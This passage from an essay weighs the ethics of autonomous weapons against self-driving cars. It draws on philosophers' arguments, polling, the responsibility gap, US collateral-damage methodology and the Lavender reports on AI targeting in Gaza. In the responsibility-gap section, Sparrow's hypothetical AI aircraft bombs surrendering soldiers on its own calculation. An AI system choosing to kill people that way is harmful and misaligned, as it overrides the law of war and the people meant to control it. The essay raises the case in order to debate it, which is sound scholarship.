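Leaving out the combatants assumes what he needs to prove. The sociopath kills only lawful targets, and the example is meant to show that something still seems wrong. Some cases can still be clear even though no exact number of lethal decisions makes a machine unacceptable, just as two apple trees in a garden are clearly not a forest even though no exact number of trees makes one.

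His reply about purpose is that a country fighting a just war may use weapons, whatever their technology, and that no weapon would make a country's attacks legitimate in an unjust war. He also thinks the purpose of using autonomous weapons could be to protect civilians and reach peace sooner. But the pilot who bombed the homes wanted peace too, and a good final goal doesn't change the fact that the plan requires someone's death.

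A just cause also doesn't permit every way of killing a lawful target. Dombrovszki himself lists blinding lasers and expanding bullets among the exceptions. International rules against both protect soldiers whom an enemy may lawfully shoot, so it is reasonable to ask whether killing by machine belongs on the list. But these bans rest largely on the injuries the weapons cause, and an autonomous drone can carry the same explosive as a piloted one. A critic would have to show that how an attacker chooses a victim can be as objectionable as the injury.

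His best reply is that commanders give the orders and bear the responsibility, so it may be enough for them to have the right intention. The machine's indifference is then "not a bug, but a feature", because armies want a tool that carries out instructions precisely and, like a rifle, has no motives of its own.

How well this works depends on how much the commander knows. A commander who sends a drone against a particular trench, after watching enemy soldiers fire from it, can have a good reason for each death that results. A commander who tells a drone to search 50 square kilometers for six hours has a reason to attack enemy soldiers in general, but has made no judgment about the particular person the drone finds. Armies also don't leave all the moral thinking to commanders. A court can convict a soldier who obeys an obviously criminal order, which would make little sense if only the commander's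 intentions mattered.

### Respect for an enemy

Other critics focus more on what attackers owe the person they kill than on the killer's state of mind. One is Peter Asaro, who founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with Robert Sparrow and two others in 2009. In 2012, he argued on human rights grounds that nobody can legitimately hand the authority to start using lethal force to an automated process. He said a person must make an informed and considered decision about the lives at stake in every use of force. A badly trained operator who has to approve a stream of targets without time to think wouldn't meet this standard, even though a human would technically be in the loop.

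Asaro suggested that similar arguments could apply to automated arrests, deportations and evictions, in which a government also overrides somebody's rights. A driverless car doesn't override anyone's rights when it brakes or changes lanes. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?*, he thinks autonomous weapons raise very different moral and legal issues than self-driving cars do.

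Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked in a 2013 report whether it might be inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they saved lives on average. He thought a machine that has no morals and can't die should not have the power of life and death over people. He called on governments to suspend work on the weapons while they agreed on rules.

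Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, gives the most careful version of the argument and openly acknowledges its weaknesses. He starts from a 1972 essay by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, which argues that even in war, whatever we intentionally do to people must be aimed at them as persons. A soldier who shoots an enemy is responding to the fact that the enemy is a fighter, and should hold fire if the enemy turns out to be a medic or tries to surrender. On this view, people can kill each other and still recognize each other's humanity. If a machine picks the target, that relationship seems to be missing, because nobody has decided that this particular person should die.

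But this version works only if the robot is the one doing the killing. Sparrow admits that we could equally well see the robot as a tool, in which case the relationship is between the target and the officer who launched it. The officer may not know who the target will be, but neither may an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometers away, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. If armies can use such weapons with respect for the enemy, it is hard to see why they couldn't use an autonomous drone that way too. One could also conclude that the older weapons are worse than we usually think.

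Sparrow therefore appeals to convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes no pain, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt for the enemy's humanity. Societies differ on what counts as mutilation, but much less on the duty to treat the dead with respect. Sparrow thinks that sending a robot to kill people expresses a similar contempt, because most people understand it that way. He concludes that the case against autonomous weapons has weaker foundations than critics have claimed but is still strong enough to justify a ban.

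### Why Sparrow treats cars differently

Sparrow coauthored the argument for banning human drivers, so he doesn't object to machines making important decisions. In his September 2026 interview with Jacobin, he found it hard to worry about a modern anti-tank mine, which can distinguish a tractor from an armored vehicle and in that sense chooses its target. He was more troubled by the idea of something like Claude selecting targets.

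He also doubted that the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia was fully autonomous. He thought people had decided that it would attack gas cylinders and had pointed it at a particular gas station, leaving it little to choose. By that reasoning, the deaths can't be blamed on a machine choosing its own victims.

This helps explain how he can favor driverless cars. A car in city traffic makes far more complicated choices than an anti-tank mine does, but it isn't choosing whom to kill. His worry about weapons arises only when a machine selects its victims with so little human input that nobody else can be said to have chosen them.

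Sparrow also gives another, less convincing reason. He rejects the idea that an autonomous weapon is acceptable as soon as it kills fewer civilians than soldiers do. He argues that a soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants isn't excused because other soldiers kill three. We can reasonably expect soldiers never to do this, so the right standard may be perfection. But we can also reasonably expect drivers never to drive drunk or text at the wheel, and he and Howard still leaned toward letting driverless cars replace people once they were safer than the average driver. The standard of perfection can explain why he treats the two machines differently only if killing on purpose, or the lack of respect, makes the difference.

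### How strong is the convention?

If the wrong depends on what people take killing by machine to mean, then their views matter. Sparrow could cite an earlier American survey that found a lot of hostility to the weapons. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a much larger one. In January 2026, the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people for the paper in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

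Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The uses ranged from analyzing satellite images to a defense system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. That system received the lowest average rating in all nine countries, but the average fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain.

The survey also asked people how far they agreed, again from 1 to 7, that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control. The answers from five of the countries don't fit together easily:

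| Country | Machines should never decide on life and death without human control | AI suggests attack options during combat | A defense system destroys enemy units by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 6.12 | 4.58 | 4.22 |
| France | 6.12 | 4.93 | 4.42 |
| Italy | 6.14 | 4.93 | 4.65 |
| Spain | 6.09 | 5.12 | 4.87 |
| United Kingdom | 6.13 | 4.45 | 3.89 |

People agreed almost completely with the principle, but on average they were lukewarm about the system rather than opposed to it. Some may have pictured a machine that shoots at tanks or missiles, since the question described a defensive system and didn't mention killing people. Jungherr and colleagues think people's ratings would have matched their moral views more closely if the question had described an offensive weapon. In Britain, 233 of the 1,000 respondents gave no rating for the defense system, so the averages leave out many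 people who were unsure.

Jungherr and colleagues also found that moral opposition to autonomous killing had almost no connection with people's views of military AI in general. It did predict lower ratings for the system that destroys enemy units by itself, but belief in the benefits of AI predicted higher ratings about four times as strongly. This is awkward for anyone who relies on a convention against the weapons, because the convention could weaken as people get used to AI in daily life.

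The researchers didn't ask respondents whether they would change their minds if autonomous weapons saved civilians. They cite other work which found that some opponents reject the weapons on principle, while others would accept them if they worked well enough. A convention like the one that protects corpses should depend less on results, since few people would approve of mutilating the dead even if it shortened a war.

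### What would the people under attack prefer?

Someone whose street is about to become a battlefield may care much more about surviving than about whether a human or a machine picks the targets. If soldiers would kill 5 civilians in every 100 attacks and drones would kill 3, most residents would presumably choose the drones. Sparrow discusses a real-world claim by Brian Williams, a defender of drone strikes, that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drones to the Pakistani army because the army's operations were much more destructive.

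Sparrow replies that this choice is close to coercion. The residents may have done nothing to cause the war, and the attacker is in effect telling them to accept one danger or face a worse one. Sparrow is right that their answer doesn't give anyone permission to attack them. But if the attack is going to happen anyway, and would be justified if soldiers carried it out, the residents' preference is still a good reason to use whatever is least likely to kill them.

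Jenkins and Purves, two of the philosophers who devised the sociopath example, later came to a similar view. *Robots and Respect* (2016), their reply to Sparrow, argues that autonomous weapons are no more disrespectful than weapons that armies already accept. It holds that sending machines is consistent with respect if sending soldiers would be permissible and the machines would probably kill fewer civilians. Jenkins and Purves thought it quite likely that machines would do better, partly because AlphaGo and Watson had beaten people at Go and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, though neither game tests whether a machine can recognize an opponent who is trying to surrender.

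However, the machines might save the lives of civilians, while the argument about respect is mostly about the combatants they are meant to kill. A soldier gains nothing from a lower rate of civilian deaths. It isn't obvious that he gains much from human control either, if a drone pilot would have killed him anyway. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, say that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter much to a combatant whether a machine or a person kills him.

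One answer is that a person might spare the target. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* points out that people can feel mercy and may choose not to kill even when killing would be permissible. During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had a clear shot at an enemy soldier running along a trench half-dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't fire because he no longer saw the man as a fascist, but as a fellow human being. Software that correctly classified the man as a combatant would have had no basis for holding fire.

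Mercy would then save lives that a count of civilian casualties leaves out. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 engagements against 2,000 enemy soldiers in total, and requiring human approval leads to 20 more civilian deaths, as in the example used to introduce the formula. If people spared 1 in 100 of those soldiers, 20 more would survive, which would equal the civilian loss. But there is no reliable figure for how often soldiers show mercy, and killings out of anger may cancel out the lives it saves. Developers could also program a drone to spare anyone who wasn't holding a weapon, though that would be a rule and not an act of mercy.

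### If the objection is right but machines save civilians

Suppose killing by machine is wrong in some way, but machines would still save those 20 civilians. The wrong could be absolute, so that no number of lives would justify it. Asaro's principle seems to be absolute in this way, since it requires a human decision for every use of force. An absolute rule is hard to accept because it would forbid a drone that killed one civilian where soldiers would kill 1,000.

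Purves, Jenkins and Strawser describe their objection as a strong reason against the weapons, but one that other reasons can outweigh, for example if the machines made significantly fewer mistakes than soldiers. They apply this to landmines. An ordinary mine explodes under anyone, while a smart one could recognize civilians and spare them. Their argument implies a serious objection to the smart mine that doesn't apply to the ordinary one, because only the smart mine chooses whom to kill. They accept this, but add that sparing civilians would be a moral improvement that has to be weighed against the objection.

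Most people would surely prefer the smart mine. The example suggests that letting a machine choose, if it is wrong, is a small wrong compared with killing civilians who could have been spared. It doesn't rule out the objection entirely. Someone who takes the objection seriously might keep the mandate when 20 lives are at stake in 1,000 engagements but drop it when 200 are. Nobody has proposed a convincing way to decide where to draw the line.

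The moral objection to letting a machine choose whom to kill conflicts with protecting civilians only when an autonomous weapon kills fewer of them than the best alternative under human control. That alternative may be a soldier with software that points out civilians. If the aided soldier does as well as the machine, even a weak moral objection is enough to favor the soldier. The hard cases are those in which no person could decide in time or stay in contact with the weapon. Many of these involve shooting down missiles, where the objection hardly applies because the machine isn't choosing a person to kill. The conflict is worst when a drone is hunting soldiers near civilians and jamming has cut off its pilot.

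## Who bears the risk, and who answers for the harm?

Suppose that in every 100 attacks on a town, an army loses 2 soldiers and kills 5 civilians. With autonomous weapons, it loses no soldiers and kills 6 civilians. One fewer person dies in total, but the townspeople are in more danger, and the army gets all the benefit.

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) defend autonomous weapons but would reject this switch. They think the weapons must put enemy civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and that the risk must be as low as the technology allows. In this example, the weapons would have to kill fewer than 5 civilians per 100 attacks, however many soldiers they saved.

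They explain why with an example about public safety. Each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, and a government can choose between several policies:

| Policy | Resulting risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Shift risk onto a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for 1 million people | 11 |
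| Protect half the people completely and halve the risk for the rest | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for 10 million people | 10 |

Shifting risk onto a minority saves more lives than halving everyone's risk, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die to make others safer. Protecting half the people completely is also unequal, but nobody ends up worse off. Simpson and Müller think a good autonomous weapon would work like this last policy, eliminating the danger to the attacker's soldiers and reducing it for enemy civilians. Rejecting the weapon because the soldiers gain more would leave the civilians at greater risk for the sake of equality.

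### Who gets a say

The people who benefit from self-driving cars are mostly the same people the cars put at risk. Someone who rides in a driverless taxi may also cross the street in front of one, and can vote for the politicians who regulate them.

Simpson and Müller imagine a version of *The Wind in the Willows* in which only Toads own cars and Rats, Badgers and Moles always walk. The walkers face a new danger they never agreed to and get nothing in return. Early tests of self-driving cars put pedestrians in a similar position. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She had never agreed to take part in a test, and nobody yet knew whether the cars would make pedestrians safer.

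Local voters don't always get their way either. In August 2023, California regulators let Waymo and Cruise expand their taxi services in San Francisco despite objections from city officials. But that October, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, the state suspended the company's driverless permits. Pedestrians who never ride in a Waymo now benefit too, since its cars injure far fewer of them than human drivers would.

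Civilians in a foreign town can't vote out the government that attacks them or suspend its permits. The three people who died in Zaporizhzhia had no say in Russia's decision to test drones there, and the test offered them no benefit.

Some weapons are much closer to the driverless taxi. If a government puts an automatic gun on a roof in its own capital to shoot down incoming drones, the people it protects are also the people a stray shot or falling wreckage might hit. In a democracy, they can demand that the government remove the gun. Weapons that attack another country can also protect civilians at home, for example by destroying rocket launchers, but then the people who live near the launchers bear the risk.

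### How much danger must a soldier accept?

Philosophers were arguing about moving risk from soldiers to civilians long before autonomous weapons were common. *Risk Taking and Force Protection* (Luban, 2011) describes an army entering a city where enemy fighters are scattered among civilians. The army can send soldiers from house to house, which endangers the soldiers, or destroy buildings from a distance with artillery and aircraft, which endangers the residents. The law of war requires armies to do everything "feasible" to avoid harming civilians by accident, but doesn't specify how much danger soldiers have to accept.

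Michael Walzer, the American philosopher who wrote *Just and Unjust Wars*, thinks soldiers have to accept some risk to protect civilians. He describes Frank Richards, a soldier in the First World War whose job was to throw grenades into French cellars in case Germans were hiding there. Richards shouted a warning first so that any civilians could come out, even though Germans might have come out shooting. Walzer thinks he did what we should expect of a soldier.

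In 2005, Asa Kasher, an Israeli philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, argued that soldiers must take risks to protect their country's civilians and anyone else under its effective control, but that an army should put its soldiers' safety ahead of the safety of other civilians.

Walzer and the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit answered with an imaginary battle. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, captures Manara, a kibbutz in northern Israel, and the Israeli army has to retake it. The civilians inside might be Israelis, American supporters of Israel, American protesters against its policies, or Lebanese villagers whom Hezbollah brought in as human shields. Walzer and Margalit think the soldiers should take the same risks in every version, because all that matters is that these people aren't fighting.

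Kasher and Yadlin replied in The New York Review of Books in June 2009 that the example was a straw man. They said their rule depended on who controls a territory, whatever the nationality of the people in it, and that Israel was responsible for everyone in Manara. They thought an army should still try to spare civilians in territory it doesn't control, but they didn't think it had to put its soldiers in extra danger. They pointed to more than 150,000 warning calls that Israel had made during its recent war in Gaza as an example of such efforts.

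Margalit and Walzer had a good answer to this. An army that has to fight its way into a kibbutz doesn't control it. They also pointed out that some people stay behind after a warning because they are old or sick, are caring for someone who is, or have nowhere to go. An army that wants to spare them has to find out whether anyone is still there, which is usually dangerous. They accepted that governments owe their own citizens many things they don't owe foreigners, such as health care. They denied only that soldiers may be less careful with foreign lives when attacking.

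Kasher and Yadlin's best argument, in *Human Life in the War on Terrorism* (2016), is that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, in Israel often a conscript, who is entitled to ask the state why it is putting his life in danger. They think the state has a good answer if the mission requires the risk, but not if it makes soldiers take the additional, "excessive" risk of separating terrorists from their neighbors after the army has warned everyone and most people have left.

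Walzer (2016), in *Response to Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin*, replies that saving innocent people is one of the reasons a government can give its soldiers. He adds that proportionality can rule out the way of attacking that is safest for soldiers, so anyone who accepts proportionality must accept some extra risk to them. He admits that "some risk" gives officers no precise guidance. Walzer's position seems stronger, because if soldiers' safety always came first, an army with better weapons could justify flattening any building it was afraid to enter. But conscripts' lives matter too, and neither side says how many soldiers an army should be willing to lose to save a given number of civilians.

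### When the soldier stays home

A state doesn't owe a robot a justification for putting it in danger. If an army can send a robot into a house, it can no longer justify shelling the house by saying a conscript would otherwise have to go in. Both sides of the argument should then want the robot to do what Richards did, and more. It could open the cellar door, call out a warning, wait for people to leave and hold its fire even after someone shoots at it.

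This caution would mostly cost money. Suppose a robot costs $20,000 and waiting means losing one extra robot for every 10 houses. The army would be paying $2,000 per house to protect the people inside, which would be hard to call excessive. Kasher and Yadlin could still object if losing the robot would make the mission fail or put nearby soldiers in danger.

Statman, in *Drones, Robots and the Ethics of War*, thinks that unmanned weapons keep soldiers out of danger and also kill fewer civilians, because they are more precise than the tanks and helicopters an army would otherwise use. Andresen, in *Putting Lethal Force on the Table*, argues that this is the wrong comparison. He thinks drones put more civilians at risk because governments use them in populated places outside active war zones, where they couldn't have used any other weapon. If Andresen is right about a particular attack, the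 weapon fails Simpson and Müller's test however precise it is, because without it there would have been no attack.

Even in a war that would happen anyway, civilians benefit only if the army is willing to risk losing the machine to protect them. Small exploding drones are cheap, but they can't wait for someone to shoot first because they destroy themselves when they attack. An army could also decide that waiting takes too long and program a robot searching a house to fire at the first sign of movement. This would protect its soldiers but leave everyone in the house in as much danger as before, or more.

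Paul Kahn, an American law professor, raises a different objection. He thinks soldiers are permitted to kill enemy soldiers because each side is defending itself against the other, so an army that faces no risk loses this justification. Statman replies that crews who fire cruise missiles or long-range artillery are often just as safe, and few people think their attacks are wrong for that reason. If Kahn were right, a country also could not justifiably use its air force to stop a massacre abroad unless its pilots were in danger. Reducing soldiers' risk therefore seems good in itself, as long as nobody else is worse off as a result.

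### Sparrow's responsibility gap

When something goes wrong, someone should answer for it. Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does. He imagines an aircraft controlled by advanced AI that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources; it has not malfunctioned or mistaken the soldiers for fighters. If a human pilot did this, a court could try the pilot for a war crime.

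Sparrow considers three candidates for blame:

- **The programmers.** They built a machine that learns from experience, so they couldn't predict or control what it would choose. They may also have warned the army about this.
- **The commander.** An officer who fires inaccurate artillery accepts the risk that a shell will go astray. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, Sparrow thinks it is unfair to punish the officer for its choice.
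- **The machine.** Punishment makes sense only for something that can suffer. If a machine could suffer as people do, sending it to war in place of a soldier would no longer spare anyone.

He compares the machine to a child soldier, who makes choices that commanders don't fully control but is too young to bear full responsibility for them. He concludes that using such weapons would be unfair either to their victims or to the officer who takes the blame.

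Sparrow's argument is about machines much more sophisticated than today's. He thought the autonomous weapons that existed in 2007 were enough like artillery for the commander to remain responsible, and the same is probably true of a drone that looks for propane tanks.

Simpson and Müller doubt that even advanced weapons would create a responsibility gap. They give the example of Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and made them fight. People readily blame Kony and his officers for the killings these children carried out. In the same way, a commander who releases an unpredictable weapon near people is responsible for that decision, even if he couldn't have predicted exactly what the weapon would do.

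They do accept that some deaths could be nobody's fault. If engineers build a bridge to a sensible standard and a flood expected once in 300 years destroys it, there may be nobody to blame. A weapon could also meet a strict standard and still kill a civilian. But people have to set that standard, test the weapon and keep it within its limits, and any of them can be at fault.

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, suggests that commanders sign a written directive before an operation, setting out what the weapon may do. She models it on the document in which patients state what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. Before signing, commanders would study the weapon in simulations, slowed down or sped up so that people could follow its decisions. The directive would make it harder for a commander to claim ignorance later, though it can't cover behavior that nobody foresaw.

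### The same gap on the road

As Dombrovszki points out, driverless cars have a responsibility gap too. Programmers usually work in teams where few people understand the whole system. An army might also reuse driverless-car software in its fighting vehicles without the programmers finding out.

It can be as hard to find someone to blame for a self-driving car crash as for a bad attack by an autonomous weapon. But people hurt in a crash may not need to find anyone to blame in order to be compensated. An insurer can pay them, or they can sue the company, and under American law a manufacturer can owe damages for a defective product even if it was careful. Simpson and Müller make a similar point about a drug company, which may owe money to patients who suffer side effects even if it did nothing wrong by selling the drug.

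Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of her death. A prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against the company, and in 2023 the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Some people thought it unjust that only the driver faced charges, but Herzberg's family didn't have to wait five years for compensation.

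The relatives of the 10 civilians whom an American drone killed in Kabul in August 2021 were in a much weaker position. The Pentagon admitted its mistake in September and offered condolence payments in October, without announcing an amount. In December it said it would not punish anyone. US law excludes most claims for harm done in combat, so the government generally decides for itself whether to pay and how much.

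People flew that drone and approved the strike, so autonomy didn't cause the lack of a legal remedy, and a critic can't count that lack as a special disadvantage of autonomous weapons. But it does weaken the comparison with cars. A taxi company that injures people can expect to pay compensation, so it has a financial reason to make its cars safer. An army usually has no such reason, whether a person or a machine chose the target.

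A government could give its army a financial incentive to kill fewer civilians by promising a fixed payment for every civilian its autonomous weapons kill, regardless of fault. If a weapon killed 6 civilians per 100 attacks and each family received $500,000, the average cost would be $30,000 per attack. A weapon that killed 3 per 100 would save the army $15,000 per attack. But families would still need the army to admit that its weapon had killed a civilian, and American officials rejected most of the reports of civilian harm in Iraq and Syria that Hathaway and Khan studied.

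## Are rules for unavoidable crashes like rules for collateral damage?

Suppose the brakes of a driverless car fail as it nears a crosswalk. The car can continue into five pedestrians, or swerve into a concrete barrier and kill its passenger. A human driver would have no time to think, but engineers wrote the car's software months earlier and could have decided then whom it should endanger. Armies also make some choices about lives in advance, such as how many civilian casualties an officer may risk without asking a superior. An engineer could write either kind of rule into a machine.

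### Whose car should swerve?

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, asked Americans about unavoidable crashes in online surveys. Most thought a car should sacrifice its passenger to save 10 pedestrians, and they judged the sacrifice about equally moral whether a human driver or software controlled the car. Even people who imagined a relative in the car with them rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the morality scale.

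Respondents didn't want to own a car that minimized deaths, though. On a scale from 1 to 100, their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them and their relative was 19, compared with 50 for a car that would protect its passengers even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians. Everyone would be safer if all cars minimized deaths, but each buyer is tempted to leave that to other people's cars.

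A government could require every car to minimize deaths, but respondents said they would be less likely to buy a driverless car under such a law. The law could therefore cause deaths by keeping people in more dangerous cars. Suppose driverless cars prevent 1,000 deaths a year and the law would prevent 5 more. If it deterred 1 buyer in 100, about 10 people would die because of the lost sales, twice as many as the law saved.

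The same researchers helped create the Moral Machine, an online game in which players choose whom a driverless car should kill. By 2018, about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made nearly 40 million choices. The scenarios varied nine factors, including how many people were in danger, how old they were and whether they were in the car or on the street. Players' strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, many people over few, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in an "eastern" group of countries that included much of Asia. MIT News reports that most players also spared pedestrians crossing legally rather than jaywalkers. Players chose to take part, so they weren't a representative sample of their countries.

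A year earlier, the German government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) had ruled out one of those preferences. Its 20 rules put human life ahead of animals and property, but they don't let a car distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. Engineers may program cars to reduce the number of injuries in general, but they may not sacrifice people who had no part in creating the danger. "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies," Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist who served on the commission, said in the Technical University of Munich's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*. The commission thought a true choice between one life and another depended too much on the situation to standardize.

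Many engineers think the debate over whom a self-driving car should hit in an unavoidable crash is a distraction. Andrew Chatham, who worked on the Google project that became Waymo, said in 2016 that its cars had never faced that choice and that the answer was almost always to brake hard. A car going 25 miles per hour on a dry road can stop in about 9 meters once the brakes take hold. Swerving uses some of the tire grip needed for braking, and it may send the car toward someone it hasn't detected.

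A real car also can't predict with certainty who will die. If braking in a straight line leaves each of five pedestrians with a 10% chance of dying, the expected toll is 0.5 deaths. If swerving has a 60% chance of killing one bystander, the expected toll is 0.6. Even someone who cares only about the number of deaths should therefore prefer braking.

The engineers are right about the dramatic cases, but self-driving cars routinely make smaller trade-offs. When a car overtakes a cyclist, every extra 10 centimeters of room it gives the cyclist puts it 10 centimeters closer to oncoming traffic. Over millions of miles, the passing distance it is set to keep could shift injuries between cyclists and people in cars, without anyone choosing a particular person to be hurt.

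### How US forces estimate civilian harm

For weapons, the most detailed public account of the American method is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction that the Pentagon has since replaced with a classified version. Suppose officers want to bomb a command post in a house, and there is an apartment block 50 meters away. Under the 2015 method they would go through these steps:

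1. They confirm that the house really is the command post and that the rules of engagement allow them to attack it. If they can't, the process stops.
2. Analysts draw a circle around the house to show how far a weapon could do harm. The radius covers the explosion and the ways the weapon could miss. If the guidance error is 6 meters and the error in the target's location is 8 meters, the combined error is 10 meters (√(6² + 8²)). Outside the circle, a person standing in the open should have less than a 10% chance of a serious wound.
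3. They look for homes, schools, tents and other civilian places inside the circle. The first circle is large enough for almost any non-nuclear weapon in the US arsenal. If it contains nothing civilian, the estimate is "low" and the analysis can end there.
4. If the apartment block is inside, they try to shrink the danger. They can choose a smaller warhead, move the aim point, or set the fuze so that the bomb explodes underground or inside the house. They can also change the direction of the attack, since most fragments fly forward.
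5. If the block is still in danger, they estimate the casualties. The commander then decides whether the expected harm is excessive and whether someone more senior has to approve the strike.

The casualty estimate is a short multiplication:

expected casualties = floor area × share of the building affected × people per square foot × casualty factor

Suppose the apartment block has three floors of 2,400 square feet each, and a quarter of that space, 1,800 square feet, lies inside the circle. If such buildings hold 5 people per 1,000 square feet at night, 9 people are in danger. The casualty factor is 1.0 near the explosion and 0.25 farther out, so the estimate is either 9 casualties or about 2, depending on the distance. It might be lower for an attack by day, when more residents are out.

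The instruction warns commanders that these figures are not "an exact science". They leave out people passing by, such as pedestrians and drivers, unless analysts have precise information about them. They also leave out secondary explosions, and analysts assume that the weapon works properly. Analysts don't have to make the estimate for many guns that troops aim directly at a target, including a tank's main gun.

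In March 2017 a US bomb aimed at two snipers in a building in West Mosul killed more than 100 civilians. According to the Pentagon, the bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there. The commander who approved the strike didn't know the civilians were inside, and the investigating officer concluded that the commander would have refused if he had known. A more exact calculation of the bomb's own effects couldn't have revealed the explosives or the civilians.

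### Limits on expected casualties

Under the 2015 instruction, who could approve a strike depended partly on a "noncombatant casualty cutoff value", a preset number of expected civilian casualties. If the estimate was above the cutoff, a higher commander had to decide and could still approve the strike. With a cutoff of 5, the officer in the example could approve the strike if the estimate was 2 but would have to ask a superior if it was 9.

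Defense Daily traces these limits to October 7, 2001, when an American drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in Kandahar. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel who ran the drone operations cell at the time, says a military lawyer blocked the strike because nobody could prove that the four people around Omar were bodyguards. Central Command later held a conference to agree on limits beforehand, so that commanders wouldn't have to argue with lawyers while a target escaped.

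The limit was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Under President Obama it was zero for most targets until late 2016, but Gersten says it would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden. Commanders could also get permission to exceed it. Gersten recalls waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for permission to risk killing 15 civilians, and says Austin agreed "100 times out of 100".

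A Pentagon spokesman told Defense Daily that US forces stopped using the limits in 2018 because they were neither effective nor useful. Analysts still estimate collateral damage, but outsiders can't read the current instruction to see what replaced the limits.

Other controls have loosened more recently. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, draws on more than a dozen current and former national security personnel and reports that the Trump administration lowered the level of authorization needed for lethal force and broadened the categories of targets. The administration's cuts to civilian-protection staff also removed people who study where civilians are, the information an estimate needs most. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) shows the center shrank from about 40 people to 9 during 2025.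 Before the cuts took full effect, the center had developed an AI assistant that, in one exercise, helped staff check information about civilians in 97% less time.

Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that Central Command was left with one of its 16 civilian-protection staff. Its leaders had warned that cutting them would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. The American air campaign in Yemen in spring 2025 killed 153 civilians, most in two strikes, but this doesn't show the cuts caused the deaths. In April 2026 a senior Pentagon official proposed restoring the program with 70 full-time staff.

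### The Lavender reports

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published *‘Lavender’*, an investigation of the software of that name, which the Israeli military used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war told him that the army had marked tens of thousands of people as suspects and, in the first weeks, had relied on the software almost completely.

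The officers also described preset limits on civilian deaths. For each junior Hamas operative, the army reportedly allowed strikes that would kill up to 15 or 20 civilians (Dawn, *Israeli officers say AI permitted killing 15-20 civilians*, 2024). For some senior commanders, it reportedly accepted more than 100. One officer said he usually spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man (reprinted in Longreads, 2024). According to Abraham, the army knew that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time.

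If an army attacked 100 people whom Lavender had marked, about 10 wouldn't be militants, and a limit of 15 civilian deaths for each target would permit up to 1,500 further deaths. The real toll could be far lower, but the attacks could kill that many civilians without anyone needing special permission.

The estimate of how many people were at home mattered just as much. Abraham's sources described software that took the number of people who normally lived in a building and reduced it by the share of the neighborhood that had supposedly left. If half the neighborhood had gone, a building that normally housed 24 people would count as 12 and fall under a limit of 15. But a family usually leaves or stays together, so all 24 might still be there, perhaps with relatives who had fled from elsewhere.

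Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting specialist, told Defense Daily that he had used outdated census figures in Iraq in 2003 and hoped that mobile phone data would improve population estimates. Human Rights Watch (2024) explains that phone data can mislead in a place like Gaza, where the power has been cut off and the phone network badly damaged. Few phones might be working in a building full of people, and a commander could conclude that it was nearly empty.

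The Israeli military denies the main claims. In a response quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it says Lavender is "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", not a list of people whom troops may attack. It "outright" rejects the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It says its rules require analysts to check each target independently, and that officers weigh civilian harm against military advantage separately for each strike. It also told the Guardian that Hamas deliberately places fighters and equipment among civilians.

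Both sides could be partly right, because the military is describing its rules and the officers are describing what people did. A database can become a target list if nobody looks closely at the names. But the two accounts of the limits directly contradict each other, because an army that applies the same limit to every junior operative isn't judging each strike separately. According to RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, outsiders can't settle such questions without full access to the military's systems, but the evidence suggests that the army used its AI tools more for speed than for accuracy.

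Lavender is the most useful case for this comparison, although it didn't launch anything and so wasn't an autonomous weapon. An army with a machine-made list of targets, an automatic estimate of civilians and a fixed limit on civilian deaths already has most of what it would need to automate the decision to strike.

### Lives against lives, and lives against advantage

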